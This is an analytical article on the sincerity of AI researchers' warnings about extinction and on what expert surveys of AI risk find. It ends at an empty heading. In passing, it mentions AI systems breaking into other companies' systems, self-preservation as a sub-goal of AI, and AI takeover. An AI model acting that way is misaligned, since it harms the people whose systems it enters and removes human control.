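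Outsiders can't settle this without seeing what the three shared and which rules applied. A company with dangerous technology needs to keep some secrets, and a safety researcher can break a reasonable rule for good motives. But whoever is right, cautious colleagues will talk to evaluators less if they can't tell which conversations could end their careers.

OpenAI did not, by either account, fire anyone for saying publicly that AI might kill everyone. Jason Wolfe had called the pace of AI development "frankly terrifying" under his own name while working there. So lab employees may risk fairly little by expressing fear in general terms, but a lot by giving the particulars behind it. If so, the public hears plenty of probabilities without enough of the facts that inform them.

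In a 2024 open letter about the right to warn of risks from advanced AI, current and former employees of AI companies wrote that confidentiality agreements and fear of retaliation kept people from disclosing those risks. They asked for anonymous reporting channels, as Huxiu's *Anthropic研究员辞职刷屏，4天7位AI大牛警告，AI或灭绝人类？* (2026) recounts.

### Is doom good marketing?

Critics of expert alarm usually say that it helps sell AI. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that sceptics see the companies' talk of a threat to humanity as part of a push to make their products seem all-powerful. A warning that the technology might overpower the human race implies that a company's chatbot will soon be worth trillions of dollars, which the company can't easily advertise outright. The warning also does the company little harm, because it concerns future models and doesn't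 require recalling the current one.

A subtler version of the criticism applies even if everyone is sincere. A 2024 paper in *AI and Ethics*, as summarised by Huxiu, argues that stories of extinction can steer public debate toward the interests of a few technology companies and crowd out existing problems such as fraud and discrimination. Huxiu adds that developers who warn of catastrophe may unintentionally become both the creators of the danger and the authorities who explain it.

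The timing in September looked suspicious, since Anthropic's share sale was only weeks away. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reported that OpenAI was preparing a share sale too. But the executives' public statements then were mostly reassuring. Nolan describes them as trying to claim that safety and capability don't inherently conflict, since more powerful models seem better at doing what users intend most of the time. That is much closer to ordinary marketing than Hubinger's post was. An investor who learns that a company has no plan for controlling its future product has reason to expect lawsuits, regulation or a forced halt.

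The marketing charge also doesn't explain why people with nothing to sell are alarmed. Geoffrey Hinton left his job at Google to speak freely, and Yoshua Bengio is an academic. Private emails from before OpenAI existed are even harder to explain as marketing. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and concluded that the answer was almost certainly no. The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Even this isn't perfect evidence of sincerity, since Altman was proposing a project to a rich man known to fear AI.

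Marketing could still affect which warnings the public hears. A company can benefit from its employees' real fear by tolerating posts about how powerful its models are while discouraging disclosures about its own mistakes. The warnings that reached the public would then be sincere but selected, and asking whether the people who posted meant what they wrote wouldn't reveal the selection.

### Donors and recruits

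Safety nonprofits have a different incentive to be alarmed. Much of their money comes from a few donors who already believe that advanced AI could be catastrophic. The largest has been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction. A nonprofit that concluded the risk was negligible would have to find new donors or close.

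Funding can distort the public mood without corrupting anyone's reasoning. If donors fund twenty groups that believe in the danger and none that doubt it, the public will hear from twenty worried groups, even if all their staff are honest. The size of the effect is uncertain, and paddo found the claims about who funded the campaigners around Coxon weaker than the other complaints. A large enough gift can also make a group more independent. Politico reported in 2024 that the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Vitalik Buterin had given the Future of Life Institute about $660 million, after which it hardly needed to please other donors. The financial incentives for optimism are much larger, since lab employees hold shares that would lose value if governments stopped AI development.

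Recruitment can fill a team with worried people before they have seen any evidence at work. Suppose 2% of qualified graduates are very worried about extinction, and they are 20 times as likely as the others to apply for jobs in AI safety. If an employer picks applicants at random, 29% of its staff will be very worried on their first day. Samuel Marks, one of the Anthropic researchers who backed Coxon, wrote that he works on safety there because he hopes to make extinction less likely, so his worry probably came before the job. Recruitment can also lower the share of worried staff, because people who are sure that the labs will kill everyone mostly refuse to work for them.

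The social world around the labs may strengthen these beliefs. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, by the programmer Ian Duncan (2026), traces much of the alarm to the rationalists, a community based online and in California and devoted to thinking clearly. Many of its members have worried about AI for two decades. Huxiu's Chinese edition, *性、AI与末日浩劫* (2026), describes a ceremony about humanity's possible extinction, held in a Berkeley concert hall in December 2025. Nearly 500 people attended, many of whom worked for organisations trying to build AI or contain it. According to the edition's summary, the people who assess AI companies and the people they assess belong to one core circle of forty or fifty acquaintances, with no rules on conflicts of interest. Duncan's essay is a polemic, and much of it concerns the community's sexual and political scandals, which have no bearing on whether AI is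 dangerous. But friends who assess each other's work may well be slow to notice mistakes they share.

Nathan Lambert complains in Interconnects that lab culture distorts employees' judgement, especially at Anthropic. This complaint applies even to employees who honestly say what they believe. His evidence is his own encounters with lab employees and a "common agreement" among friends who work elsewhere, so it also reflects the mood of a circle with its own shared views. Lambert also supports open models, whose weights anyone can download, and worries that a frightened public will restrict them.

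Coxon's thread offers some support for Lambert. According to Nolan, Coxon wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", but that Anthropic's staff understand them well. The two companies build similar systems and have had similar incidents. If one company's employees are much more frightened than the other's, something besides the technical evidence must explain it, such as hiring, company culture or how long people have spent thinking about the question. This doesn't mean Anthropic's staff are the ones who are wrong.

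### Telling sincerity from strategy

People often test sincerity by asking why those who believe AI could kill everyone go on building it. Marks attributed this to commercial incentives and the belief that less responsible developers would otherwise build it first. That belief is convenient, but people can hold convenient beliefs sincerely. Someone may also fear the outcome while enjoying the research and needing the salary. So continuing to work at a lab is weak evidence of insincerity.

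A better test is to compare what people say to audiences that want different things. Companies have to describe serious risks in the prospectus for a share sale, and Nolan pointed out that these might include existential ones. A company can be sued for misleading investors, so it has less freedom in a prospectus than in an interview, though lawyers also tend to list every danger they can think of to protect the company. Anonymous surveys are useful for a similar reason, because researchers can answer without others knowing what they said.

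Some survey methods hide each person's view even from the surveyor. For example, each employee could toss a coin in private, answer "yes" on heads whatever they think, and answer truthfully on tails. No one else could tell whether the coin had decided a particular "yes". But if 65% answered "yes", about 50 points would come from the coin and the other 15 from the half who answered truthfully, so about 30% of the staff would hold the view in question. Comparing that figure with what the same staff say publicly would show whether they were understating or exaggerating their alarm.

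When no such survey exists, observers look for costly signals, meaning acts that are hard to fake. The economist Michael Spence developed the idea in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). An act separates sincere people from pretenders only if pretenders would lose more by it than they hope to gain. Most of the September statements were weak signals by this standard, because they required little sacrifice. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote, in a post that Zeteo reproduced, that he would burn his equity "in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, but the trade was hypothetical. When Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, paddo objected that this "cost nothing and changed nothing".

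By his own account, Coxon did give something up by leaving Anthropic. He told Axios that his shares were two months from vesting when he left, so he had nothing to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. Axios did not report what the shares were worth. Some critics claim that he had worked there for only six weeks, while Marcus says that people have spread lies about how long he was there. The dispute hardly matters here, because employees must work there for six months before any shares vest.

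The forfeited shares are strong evidence that Coxon wasn't promoting Anthropic, but weaker evidence against other motives. He kept his shares in OpenAI, which could gain if a rival suffered, although he attacked both companies and a general slowdown would probably hurt both. Someone who wanted a career as a campaigner might also be willing to give up the shares. But Coxon was probably sincere. He couldn't have counted on fame, because earlier resignations had reached only a small fraction as many people, and even Lambert, who thinks the press coverage was coordinated, believes he acted in good faith.

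Knowing that an alarmed researcher is sincere adds less to the case for danger than people tend to assume. Suppose a researcher has a 40% chance of being sincerely alarmed if AI is dangerous and a 20% chance if it is safe, plus a further 20% chance of pretending to be alarmed in either case. Alarm that may or may not be sincere is then 1.5 times as likely if AI is dangerous (60% against 40%), and raises a 5% belief in danger to about 7%. If the researcher makes a sacrifice that proves the alarm is sincere, the ratio rises to 2 (40% against 20%) and the belief to between 9% and 10%. The proof adds only about two percentage points because researchers can be sincerely alarmed even if AI is safe.

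People make great sacrifices for false beliefs. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and colleagues, describes a small American group whose members left jobs and gave away possessions in 1954 because they expected a flood to destroy much of the world on 21 December. Their sacrifices were strong evidence that they believed what they said. AI researchers have far better reasons for their views than the flood group did, but an observer has to examine those reasons to know this, because the sacrifices would look the same either way.

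## What do formal surveys of AI researchers find?

Surveys also reach researchers who never resign over AI risk, post about it or talk to reporters. The typical respondent is less worried about extinction than the people who raised the alarm in September 2026, but doesn't rule it out. Researchers are much more worried about smaller disasters, and many would like AI development to slow down.

The main result of the newest survey, reported in early November in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), is that more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. This is striking because people seldom want less progress in their own field. But "slowing or stopping" covers very different policies, so the majority would include both someone who wants labs to take a few extra months over each model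 and someone who wants a permanent ban. Support for a slowdown also doesn't imply a fear of extinction, since many who signed the 2023 pause letter were worried about fraud and lost jobs. And we can't tell from a majority figure how common a view is across the whole field without knowing who was sampled and how the question was worded. A poll of safety researchers alone would probably have found a similar majority in any recent year.

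### Catastrophes short of extinction

Forecasters have given more precise answers about disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. One question concerned a global catastrophe caused by AI, defined as the death of over a tenth of the world's population within five years. That would be about 800 million deaths, far more than any war has killed but far short of extinction.

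The panel answered for different imagined worlds. In the slow one, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The median expert gave these probabilities of a catastrophe:

| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

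The institute describes this as a roughly fivefold increase in risk. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, from a tiny base. Each row assumes a particular speed of progress, so neither is an overall forecast. An expert who held the median views, thought the two speeds equally likely and ignored any speed in between would put the risk by 2100 at 6%.

Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that speed matters because it leaves governments and the public less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting before a larger one killed hundreds of millions of people.

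The panel thought a smaller disaster was more likely than not. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70%. Members of the public gave 35%, so the experts were more worried than the public on this question. If such an event happens, experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it comes by 2035 and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% gives roughly 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031. The threshold is low enough that a single airliner crash caused by AI would meet it. The panel most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

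Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report numbers that look far more alarming. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. Participants needed two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The panel therefore consisted of specialists in the harms of AI, including policy advisers, rather than a cross-section of the people who build it.

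Of the 826 people invited directly by the team or nominated by other participants, 163 (20%) completed the survey. Most of the rest of the panel, about 40% of the total, must have come through professional networks and a public self-nomination form.

The team divided AI's dangers into 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. For each risk, they split 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. Assuming that companies and governments carried on as they were, the experts gave the catastrophic level an average of at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks.

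| Risk | Average probability of catastrophe by 2030 |
|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% |
| Competitive dynamics (a careless race between developers or states) | 16.6% |
| False information | 12.8% |

Saeri and colleagues defined "catastrophic" as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to things like democracy and privacy. They raised the financial threshold from $10 billion after a pilot because some of the risks already cost more than that every year. Even $100 billion is not an enormous sum over five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's report, the FBI reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025 alone. Five such years would exceed the threshold, though AI caused only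 part of those losses. An expert could therefore expect a catastrophe in this sense without expecting anyone to die, so the finding about 18 of 24 risks is evidence about large harms but tells us almost nothing about extinction.

The averages imply only that the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 should be no lower than the highest single figure, 21.5%. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give an 85% chance, but Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way because they never asked for the combined probability and the risks overlap. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, for example, that one disaster could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

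Experts thought precautions would help a good deal. When they assumed that companies and governments made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell to about 12%, and their estimate for AI pursuing the wrong goals fell from about 17% to 9%. Five of the 24 risks stayed above 10%, and none fell below 5%. The experts may have pictured quite different precautions, though, because the team deliberately kept the description short.

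The two panels' estimates are hard to reconcile, even allowing for their different definitions. The institute's experts gave a roughly 16% chance of an event by 2031 that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. Saeri's panel gave a chance of over 21% of a catastrophe by 2030 from dangerous capabilities alone, though its threshold was a million deaths. Part of the gap may exist because Saeri and colleagues reported means while the institute reported medians, and because Saeri's experts could also count damage to democracy or privacy. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their panel may be less well calibrated than professional forecasters, and that people who volunteer for surveys about AI risk may worry more than other experts do.

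### Extinction and permanent loss of control

The highest estimates come from people who work on existential risk. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders and prominent thinkers in the field, polled the people due to attend. Fifty-nine agreed to have their answers published. The question was: "What is the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100?" The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. Answers ranged from 5% to 95%, and nine people gave 70% or more.

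The question did not mention AI, so respondents could have included nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, although most presumably had AI chiefly in mind. The word "disempowerment" was a bigger source of ambiguity. One respondent put extinction below 10% but thought permanent disempowerment considerably more likely, and added that it might not even be bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. So the 25% covers more than extinction, and some respondents might not call every outcome it covers a disaster.

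The organisers pointed out that this group was self-selected. But it's useful to know what the leaders think, because they advise governments, direct research and supply many of the quotes observers use to gauge the mood.

A broader group last answered a similar question in 2023, when Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) dates the survey to October of that year. The researchers were drawn from six publication venues, up from two in 2022. AI Impacts invited about 20,000 people, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, so about one in seven answered.

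AI Impacts worded its extinction question differently for different respondents. In the version that Kestin and Soares later adapted for their Harvard audience, 1,321 researchers gave the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. The 14.4% mean that people also quote from this survey comes from another version, which set a limit of 100 years. The lowest estimate among the 59 safety leaders was 5%, the same as the broader group's median.

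Many researchers can be concerned even when the median is low. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. When asked about AI that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, yet 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimistic on balance but also worried about disaster. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good outcomes.

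These figures, including the 5%, are three years old and may not reflect what AI researchers believe today. The researchers answered less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and long before AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, but in June 2026 its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon".

### What researchers worry about most

A probability doesn't show how much a person thinks about a danger. Researchers at University College London instead asked, "What worries you most about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Tech Brew (2025) reported that 4,260 researchers took part in the summer of 2024, 71% of them with doctorates. They came from industry, universities and governments in more than 90 countries, according to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*. *What are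 AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, March 2026) reports that only 3% named existential risk.

Some of the 97% of researchers who didn't name existential risk may still take it seriously. A researcher who gives extinction a 5% chance may well worry more about disinformation, which is already happening. If the team had asked for every serious worry, existential risk would probably have appeared more often. Similarly, voters are much more likely to say that AI could end humanity than to name it as a top issue.

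Still, the open question has an advantage over asking for a probability, because it doesn't suggest the idea of extinction to respondents. If dread of human extinction had been typical among AI researchers in 2024, more than 3% of them should have mentioned it. O'Donovan and colleagues set out to check whether the public debate, which they describe as dominated by "a few powerful voices", represented what researchers think, and this evidence suggests that it did not.

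Tech Brew reported that most of the researchers (54%) also thought AI had more benefits than risks, while 33% thought the two were about equal and 9% thought the risks were greater. The survey took place before reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and well before the break-ins of 2026. The survey team say the value of the answers lay "not in their predictive power" but in showing how people close to the technology perceived its risks at the time.

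Researchers who have studied recursive self-improvement closely are more worried about it. Severin Field, who ran the 2025 questionnaire on p(doom), and colleagues interviewed 25 leading researchers from frontier labs and universities. Twenty of them ranked the automation of AI research among the most serious AI risks. The interviewers tried to include a range of views, but they chose academics who had published on recursive improvement, and people who publish on a subject are likely to think it matters, so the result doesn't estimate the share of all AI researchers who would agree. The interviews are more useful for showing the reasoning of people who know the subject, some of whom work where the automation is happening.

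Other specialists don't share a single dominant fear. Saeri and colleagues asked their whole panel to pick the three risks that concerned them most over the next five years. Weapons and cyberattacks was the most common choice at 26.8%, while centralisation of power got 23.5% and disinformation 22.1%.

Of the 59 safety leaders, 43 thought their community should devote more resources to the danger of people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, the leaders slightly favored putting fewer resources into preventing AI itself from taking over, although those who expected human-level AI soonest leaned toward more. They were judging where extra effort would do the most good, so a person could favor less work on the danger they feared most if it already got a lot.

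### What lab staff expect

The surveys so far provide little information about the staff of frontier labs as a whole. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues), which Anthropic published in October 2026, compared the company's staff with the American public. It found that 91% of staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. Over half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of US workers expected this of their own jobs.

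A Korean summary of the report, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), lists samples of 1,334 staff and 10,980 US adults, all surveyed in August. That was before Jacob Coxon resigned, so the September alarm can't have influenced the staff's answers.

The two groups had similar views of what AI could already do. In both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. The groups mainly disagreed about how good AI would become. Employees may expect more because they see more of the technology, but they also chose to join a company betting on rapid progress.

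None of these questions were about danger, and someone could expect a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and be happy about it. But expectations of progress affect estimates of risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts rated a catastrophe this century five times as likely if AI progress is rapid. If Anthropic's staff are confident that it will be, some of them could be more frightened than outside experts even if both groups agree on how dangerous very capable AI would be.

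### The results side by side

The table gives the main question and result from each survey, with the newest publication first.

| Survey | Who answered, and when | What they were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported by Sandle | AI researchers; reported November 2026 | Views on frontier AI development | More than half favoured slowing or stopping it |
| Sacher and colleagues | 1,334 Anthropic staff and 10,980 US adults; August 2026 | Whether AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | Yes: 91% of staff, 39% of US adults |
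| Forecasting Research Institute | Panel of AI experts, superforecasters and the public; May–June 2026 | Probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing over 10% of people by 2100 | Median expert: 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| Saeri and colleagues | 272 specialists in AI risk; September–November 2025 | Probability, for each of 24 risks, of over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or similar harm by 2030 | At least 10% for 18 risks |
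| Summit on Existential Security | 59 AI safety and existential risk leaders; February 2026 | Probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | 4,260 AI researchers; summer 2024 | "What worries you most about AI?" | 3% named existential risk |
| Interviews by Field and colleagues | 25 leading researchers; 2025 | Views on automated AI research | 20 ranked it among the gravest risks |
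| Grace and colleagues | 2,778 authors of AI papers, 1,321 of whom got this wording; October 2023 | Probability that AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |

Each row measures something different. A journalist could accurately report the 3% to make a story calm, or the 25% or the 18 risks to make it frightening.

### Where the surveys agree

Researchers who gave a probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment typically put it well below half but well above zero. Even the median safety leader gives humanity a 75% chance of avoiding both this century. But engineers and regulators wouldn't normally accept such odds. Saeri and colleagues note that many risk management frameworks would class a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, and their definition of catastrophe is far milder than extinction. A researcher can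 therefore think that AI will probably turn out well and still find the current level of risk outrageous.

People across these groups worry about faster progress. The institute's experts estimated a higher risk if progress is rapid. Safety leaders who expected human-level AI sooner tended to give higher estimates of existential risk, although the correlation was weak (−0.25). Most of the researchers in Field's interviews feared the automation of AI research, the development most likely to speed up progress. The majority in favour of slowing or stopping frontier development fits this pattern.

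Experts also broadly support government action. Saeri's panel gave the most responsibility for dealing with AI's risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies, and little to the users and members of the public whom they considered most exposed. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 50% chance that the US, UK or EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after that survey closed, the US government forced Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two of its models. This didn't count as restricting an initial release, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it shows that such a restriction was plausible.

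The survey results match the most quoted estimate from the September alarm much less closely. Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. The institute's median expert, even assuming rapid progress, put the chance of losing a tenth of the population by 2050 at 5%. Hubinger might not have stood out among the 59 safety leaders, however. The public mood in September therefore seemed closer to the views of people who work on existential risk than to those of AI experts in general.

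## Why do the surveys disagree, and how far can they be trusted?

Surveys have put AI researchers' fear of extinction at 3%, 5% and 25%, and all three figures can be right. The 3% is the share of researchers who named existential risk as their biggest worry about AI. The 5% and 25% are median estimates of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, the first from published AI researchers and the second from leaders in AI safety. If a hundred researchers each put that chance at 5%, and it is the biggest AI worry for three of them, surveyors could correctly report either 3% or 5%, depending on what they asked. The two groups behind the 5% and 25% figures do disagree, but differences in wording and in who took part make it hard to tell by how much.

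### What the 3% leaves out

The 3% depends on how the survey team sorted the answers. O'Donovan and colleagues sorted 3,718 written replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning each reply to up to three. They put 3.4% under existential risk, 4.0% under a separate "alignment and control" category, and another 4.6% under "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" combined. One reply under "safety" was "AGI is approaching but we are not ready in terms of safety", which a different team might well have filed under existential risk. Together the five categories cover at most 12% of replies, and less if some replies fell into more than one.

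Even the most common worry in this survey, malicious use, got only 10.6%, so one broad category for losing control of AI might have ranked near the top instead of sixteenth. However, not everyone in the five categories feared a catastrophe. Ananya Karanam, who did most of the sorting, wrote for Responsible AI UK that subjective judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", but still concluded that such fears are a small part of what worries researchers.

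Open questions also tend to pick up threats that are "top of mind", as Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that runs large opinion surveys, notes. This is different from measuring how likely people think a threat is. About 7% of Americans and 11% of Dutch respondents mentioned AI when the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch nonprofit, asked the public an open question. But when YouGov asked about the danger by name in April 2023, 46% of Americans said they were concerned that AI would end the human race.

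### Small changes of wording

AI Impacts gave each researcher in its 2023 survey one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. The three groups should therefore have held much the same views, and any large difference between their answers must come mainly from the wording. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, give the results:

| What the researcher estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
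|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Probability that human inability to control future advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Probability that future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The 10% is logically inconsistent with the first 5%. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction (terrorists could also use it to design a weapon), so extinction from loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Chance probably doesn't explain this, because the same two wordings also produced 5% and 10% in 2022. People often find a specific story more believable than a vague one that includes it, and that probably happened here.

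All the respondents also divided 100 percentage points among five possible outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". They were told to assume that someone would build machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, which should, if anything, have raised their estimates of the risk. The median for the worst outcome was again 5%, but the mean was only 9%. Having to divide the points among good and bad outcomes seems to have restrained the most pessimistic respondents.

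Wording had an even larger effect on forecasts of when AI would overtake people. AI Impacts asked some researchers about every *task* and others about every *occupation*. The first group gave a 50% chance that machines could do them all better than people by 2047, and the second group gave 2116. The 69-year gap is hard to explain, because machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. If such a small change in wording can move a forecast by decades, a difference of a few percentage points between two surveys of extinction risk means very little.

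Answers from a single group of people can support opposite headlines. In Field's 2025 survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. Those figures add up to 120%, so at least about a fifth of respondents must have agreed with both. The two views are compatible, since a danger can be both real and exaggerated.

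The same caution applies to Sandle's report that more than half of researchers now favour slowing or stopping frontier development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers which speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 35% chose slower while 38% chose faster. Opinion may well have shifted since then, but we can't tell by how much from these surveys, because one asked about optimism and the other about policy.

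### Percentages and odds

The most extreme effect comes from a 2023 study by the Forecasting Research Institute. College graduates gave a median probability of 5% that humanity would go extinct by 2100 from any cause. In a follow-up, the institute gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, before asking them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. The two methods gave answers almost as far apart for extinction caused by AI.

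The follow-up changed two things at once, so it doesn't show whether the odds format or the examples had the larger effect. It also doesn't show that the lower answer is better. A probability of 5% looks small on a scale from 0 to 100, but the same probability written as 1 in 20 looks enormous next to the odds of a lightning strike. An answer of 1 in 15 million implies that human extinction this century, from any cause including nuclear war, is fifty times less likely than the lightning death in the example. Few people would defend that after thinking about it. The graduates probably had no settled estimate and based their answers on the numbers in front of them.

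AI researchers might do the same, which would make their 5% nearly meaningless. Katja Grace of AI Impacts thinks this is unlikely. A researcher whose real guess was one in a million, but who felt obliged to enter a whole number, would put 0 or 1, not 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which are unlikely to be attempts to express a tiny number. These are good arguments against the idea that researchers secretly believe the risk is one in millions, but weaker ones against the more modest suspicion that someone who would say "1 in 100" rounds it up to 5% when asked for a percentage. AI Impacts could test this by asking a random half of its next sample for odds instead of a percentage.

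### Who gets the question

Two groups can give very different answers to nearly the same question. Kestin and Soares asked their Harvard audience a slightly changed version of the AI Impacts question before the talk and got a median of 50%, ten times the researchers' figure. The changes may explain some of the gap, but most of it probably comes from who attends a talk about the end of the world. Answers also vary with expertise. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster at 0.38%, although the two groups had months to persuade each other.

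The 25% given by leaders polled before the Summit on Existential Security is therefore unsurprising. One critic called the exercise an echo chamber, saying that the organisers invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, gave them memos by central figures in that circle, polled them, and then reported that leaders in the field agreed. The critic guessed that the circle accounts for perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk. Another critic asked whether the organisers had invited the sharpest dissenters from each camp, such as campaigners for a complete pause.

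An organiser accepted that a meeting about existential risk selects people who worry about it, and that the memos could have had some influence. But attendees' votes had largely decided which memos got attention, and many people had probably answered before reading any, though the organiser didn't have full data on this. The published results also stressed how widely the attendees disagreed.

The complaint about the memos seems stronger for the leaders' priorities than for their 25% estimate. Several popular memos argued for more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power, and 43 of the 59 respondents then asked for more such work. The leaders' estimates of extinction had presumably formed over years. The selection of guests affects both results, and no change in the wording could remove that effect. The 25% fairly describes the people who came, but averaging it with the 5% would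 wrongly treat both groups as samples of the same population.

### Does knowledge bring concern, or concern bring knowledge?

Field tried to find out *why* experts disagree. Field sent the questionnaire to NeurIPS conference authors, about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship. Field also held that fellowship, which paid for the project. The survey received 111 replies, a response rate of about 10%. Roughly two-thirds came from academics, 16% from industry and 9% from safety researchers.

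Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how much they agreed with nine statements about AI. Only 87 of them went on to read one of four short passages, assigned at random, and rate the statements again.

Field's summary misstates the most quotable result. According to the summary, only 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence, the claim that AI systems with different goals would share sub-goals such as self-preservation. The detailed results show that 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. The remaining 16% or so knew a little, so at least 37% had heard of it. Familiarity was still low for one of the central arguments in the debate.

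People who knew the safety ideas better tended to be more concerned. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the rest. But the link was often weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and believing that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so one accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other.

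Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. If so, sceptics would worry more if they read more, because they would learn about the danger. Alternatively, people who are already worried may choose to study AI safety, while those who regard AI as an ordinary tool have no reason to learn the vocabulary. People who know a field's terms are probably more likely than others to share its concerns or beliefs, whether the field is epidemiology or astrology, so a link between knowing AI safety terms and worrying about AI doesn't show that the worry is justified.

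Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern and said they did not know how to interpret it, for the same reason. Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines gave a median extinction risk of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. One table in their paper shows a much stronger link, with 71% of the first group giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance. But another table puts that group's median for the same outcomes at 5%. These two figures can't both be right, so the 71% is best ignored.

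Experiments can separate the two readings, because the researchers decide who learns what. Field's passages produced no significant change in opinion, but they took less than five minutes to read and few people read each one. At Harvard, people who had known a little about the subject raised their estimates by an average of 12 percentage points after hearing the arguments for about an hour. So the arguments can cause concern, as the first reading requires. That doesn't show the concern is correct, since a good speaker can also persuade newcomers of something false. The self-described experts at Harvard had arrived with estimates much like the newcomers', which counts against the view that study steadily reveals more danger, though the audience was too unusual to settle the question.

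### The people who didn't answer

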